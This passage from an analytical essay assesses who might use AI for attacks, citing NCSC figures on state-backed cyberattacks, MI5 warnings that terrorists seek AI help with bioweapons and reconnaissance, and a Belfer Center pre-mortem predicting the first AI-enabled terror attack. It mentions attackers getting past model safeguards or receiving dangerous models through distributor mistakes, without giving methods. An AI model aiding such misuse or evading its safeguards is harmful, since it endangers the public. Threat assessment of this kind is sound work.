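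The mix of attackers also depends on the target. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report from the defense think tank RUSI. The mix for online fraud would probably be very different. The mix may also change over time. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale, and less skilled attackers might then be able to join in.

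### Terrorists and predictions

Intelligence agencies have another source of evidence because they investigate suspects, not just accounts. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reported that he was concerned extremist groups might use AI to develop such weapons. That warning was about a possibility, but he also said terrorists were already "seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies", as quoted in Adler's *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026).

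A year earlier, McCallum had said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for weapons research, the American broadcaster KION reported. Those attempts are evidence of intent, but not of ability. He also said in 2026 that extreme right-wing terrorism tends to involve young people, and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old. A suspect that young is almost certainly a novice.

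Neither MI5 nor Anthropic has reported an attacker with both the scientific skill and the intent that an assessor might assume. MI5's suspects may want to kill people but have no known ability to make a biological weapon, while the scientists Anthropic described have relevant training but no known wish to hurt anyone. Someone with both could still exist, as the FBI's conclusion about the anthrax letters suggests. MI5 now has an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* welcomes as a creative response. If companies shared their findings with the center, it could check whether any suspect under investigation is also among their banned users.

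Researchers can also avoid relying on cases that companies select by making predictions before an attack happens. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) make nine predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI makes possible, and describe two hypothetical scenarios. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, concentrates on mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack. This focus is useful alongside classifying attackers by skill, because a distributor's mistake could give a dangerous model to people who could never have stolen it or got past its safeguards. The predictions are also specific enough for events to prove them wrong, unlike a framework that mentions only "bad actors", which almost any attacker would fit.
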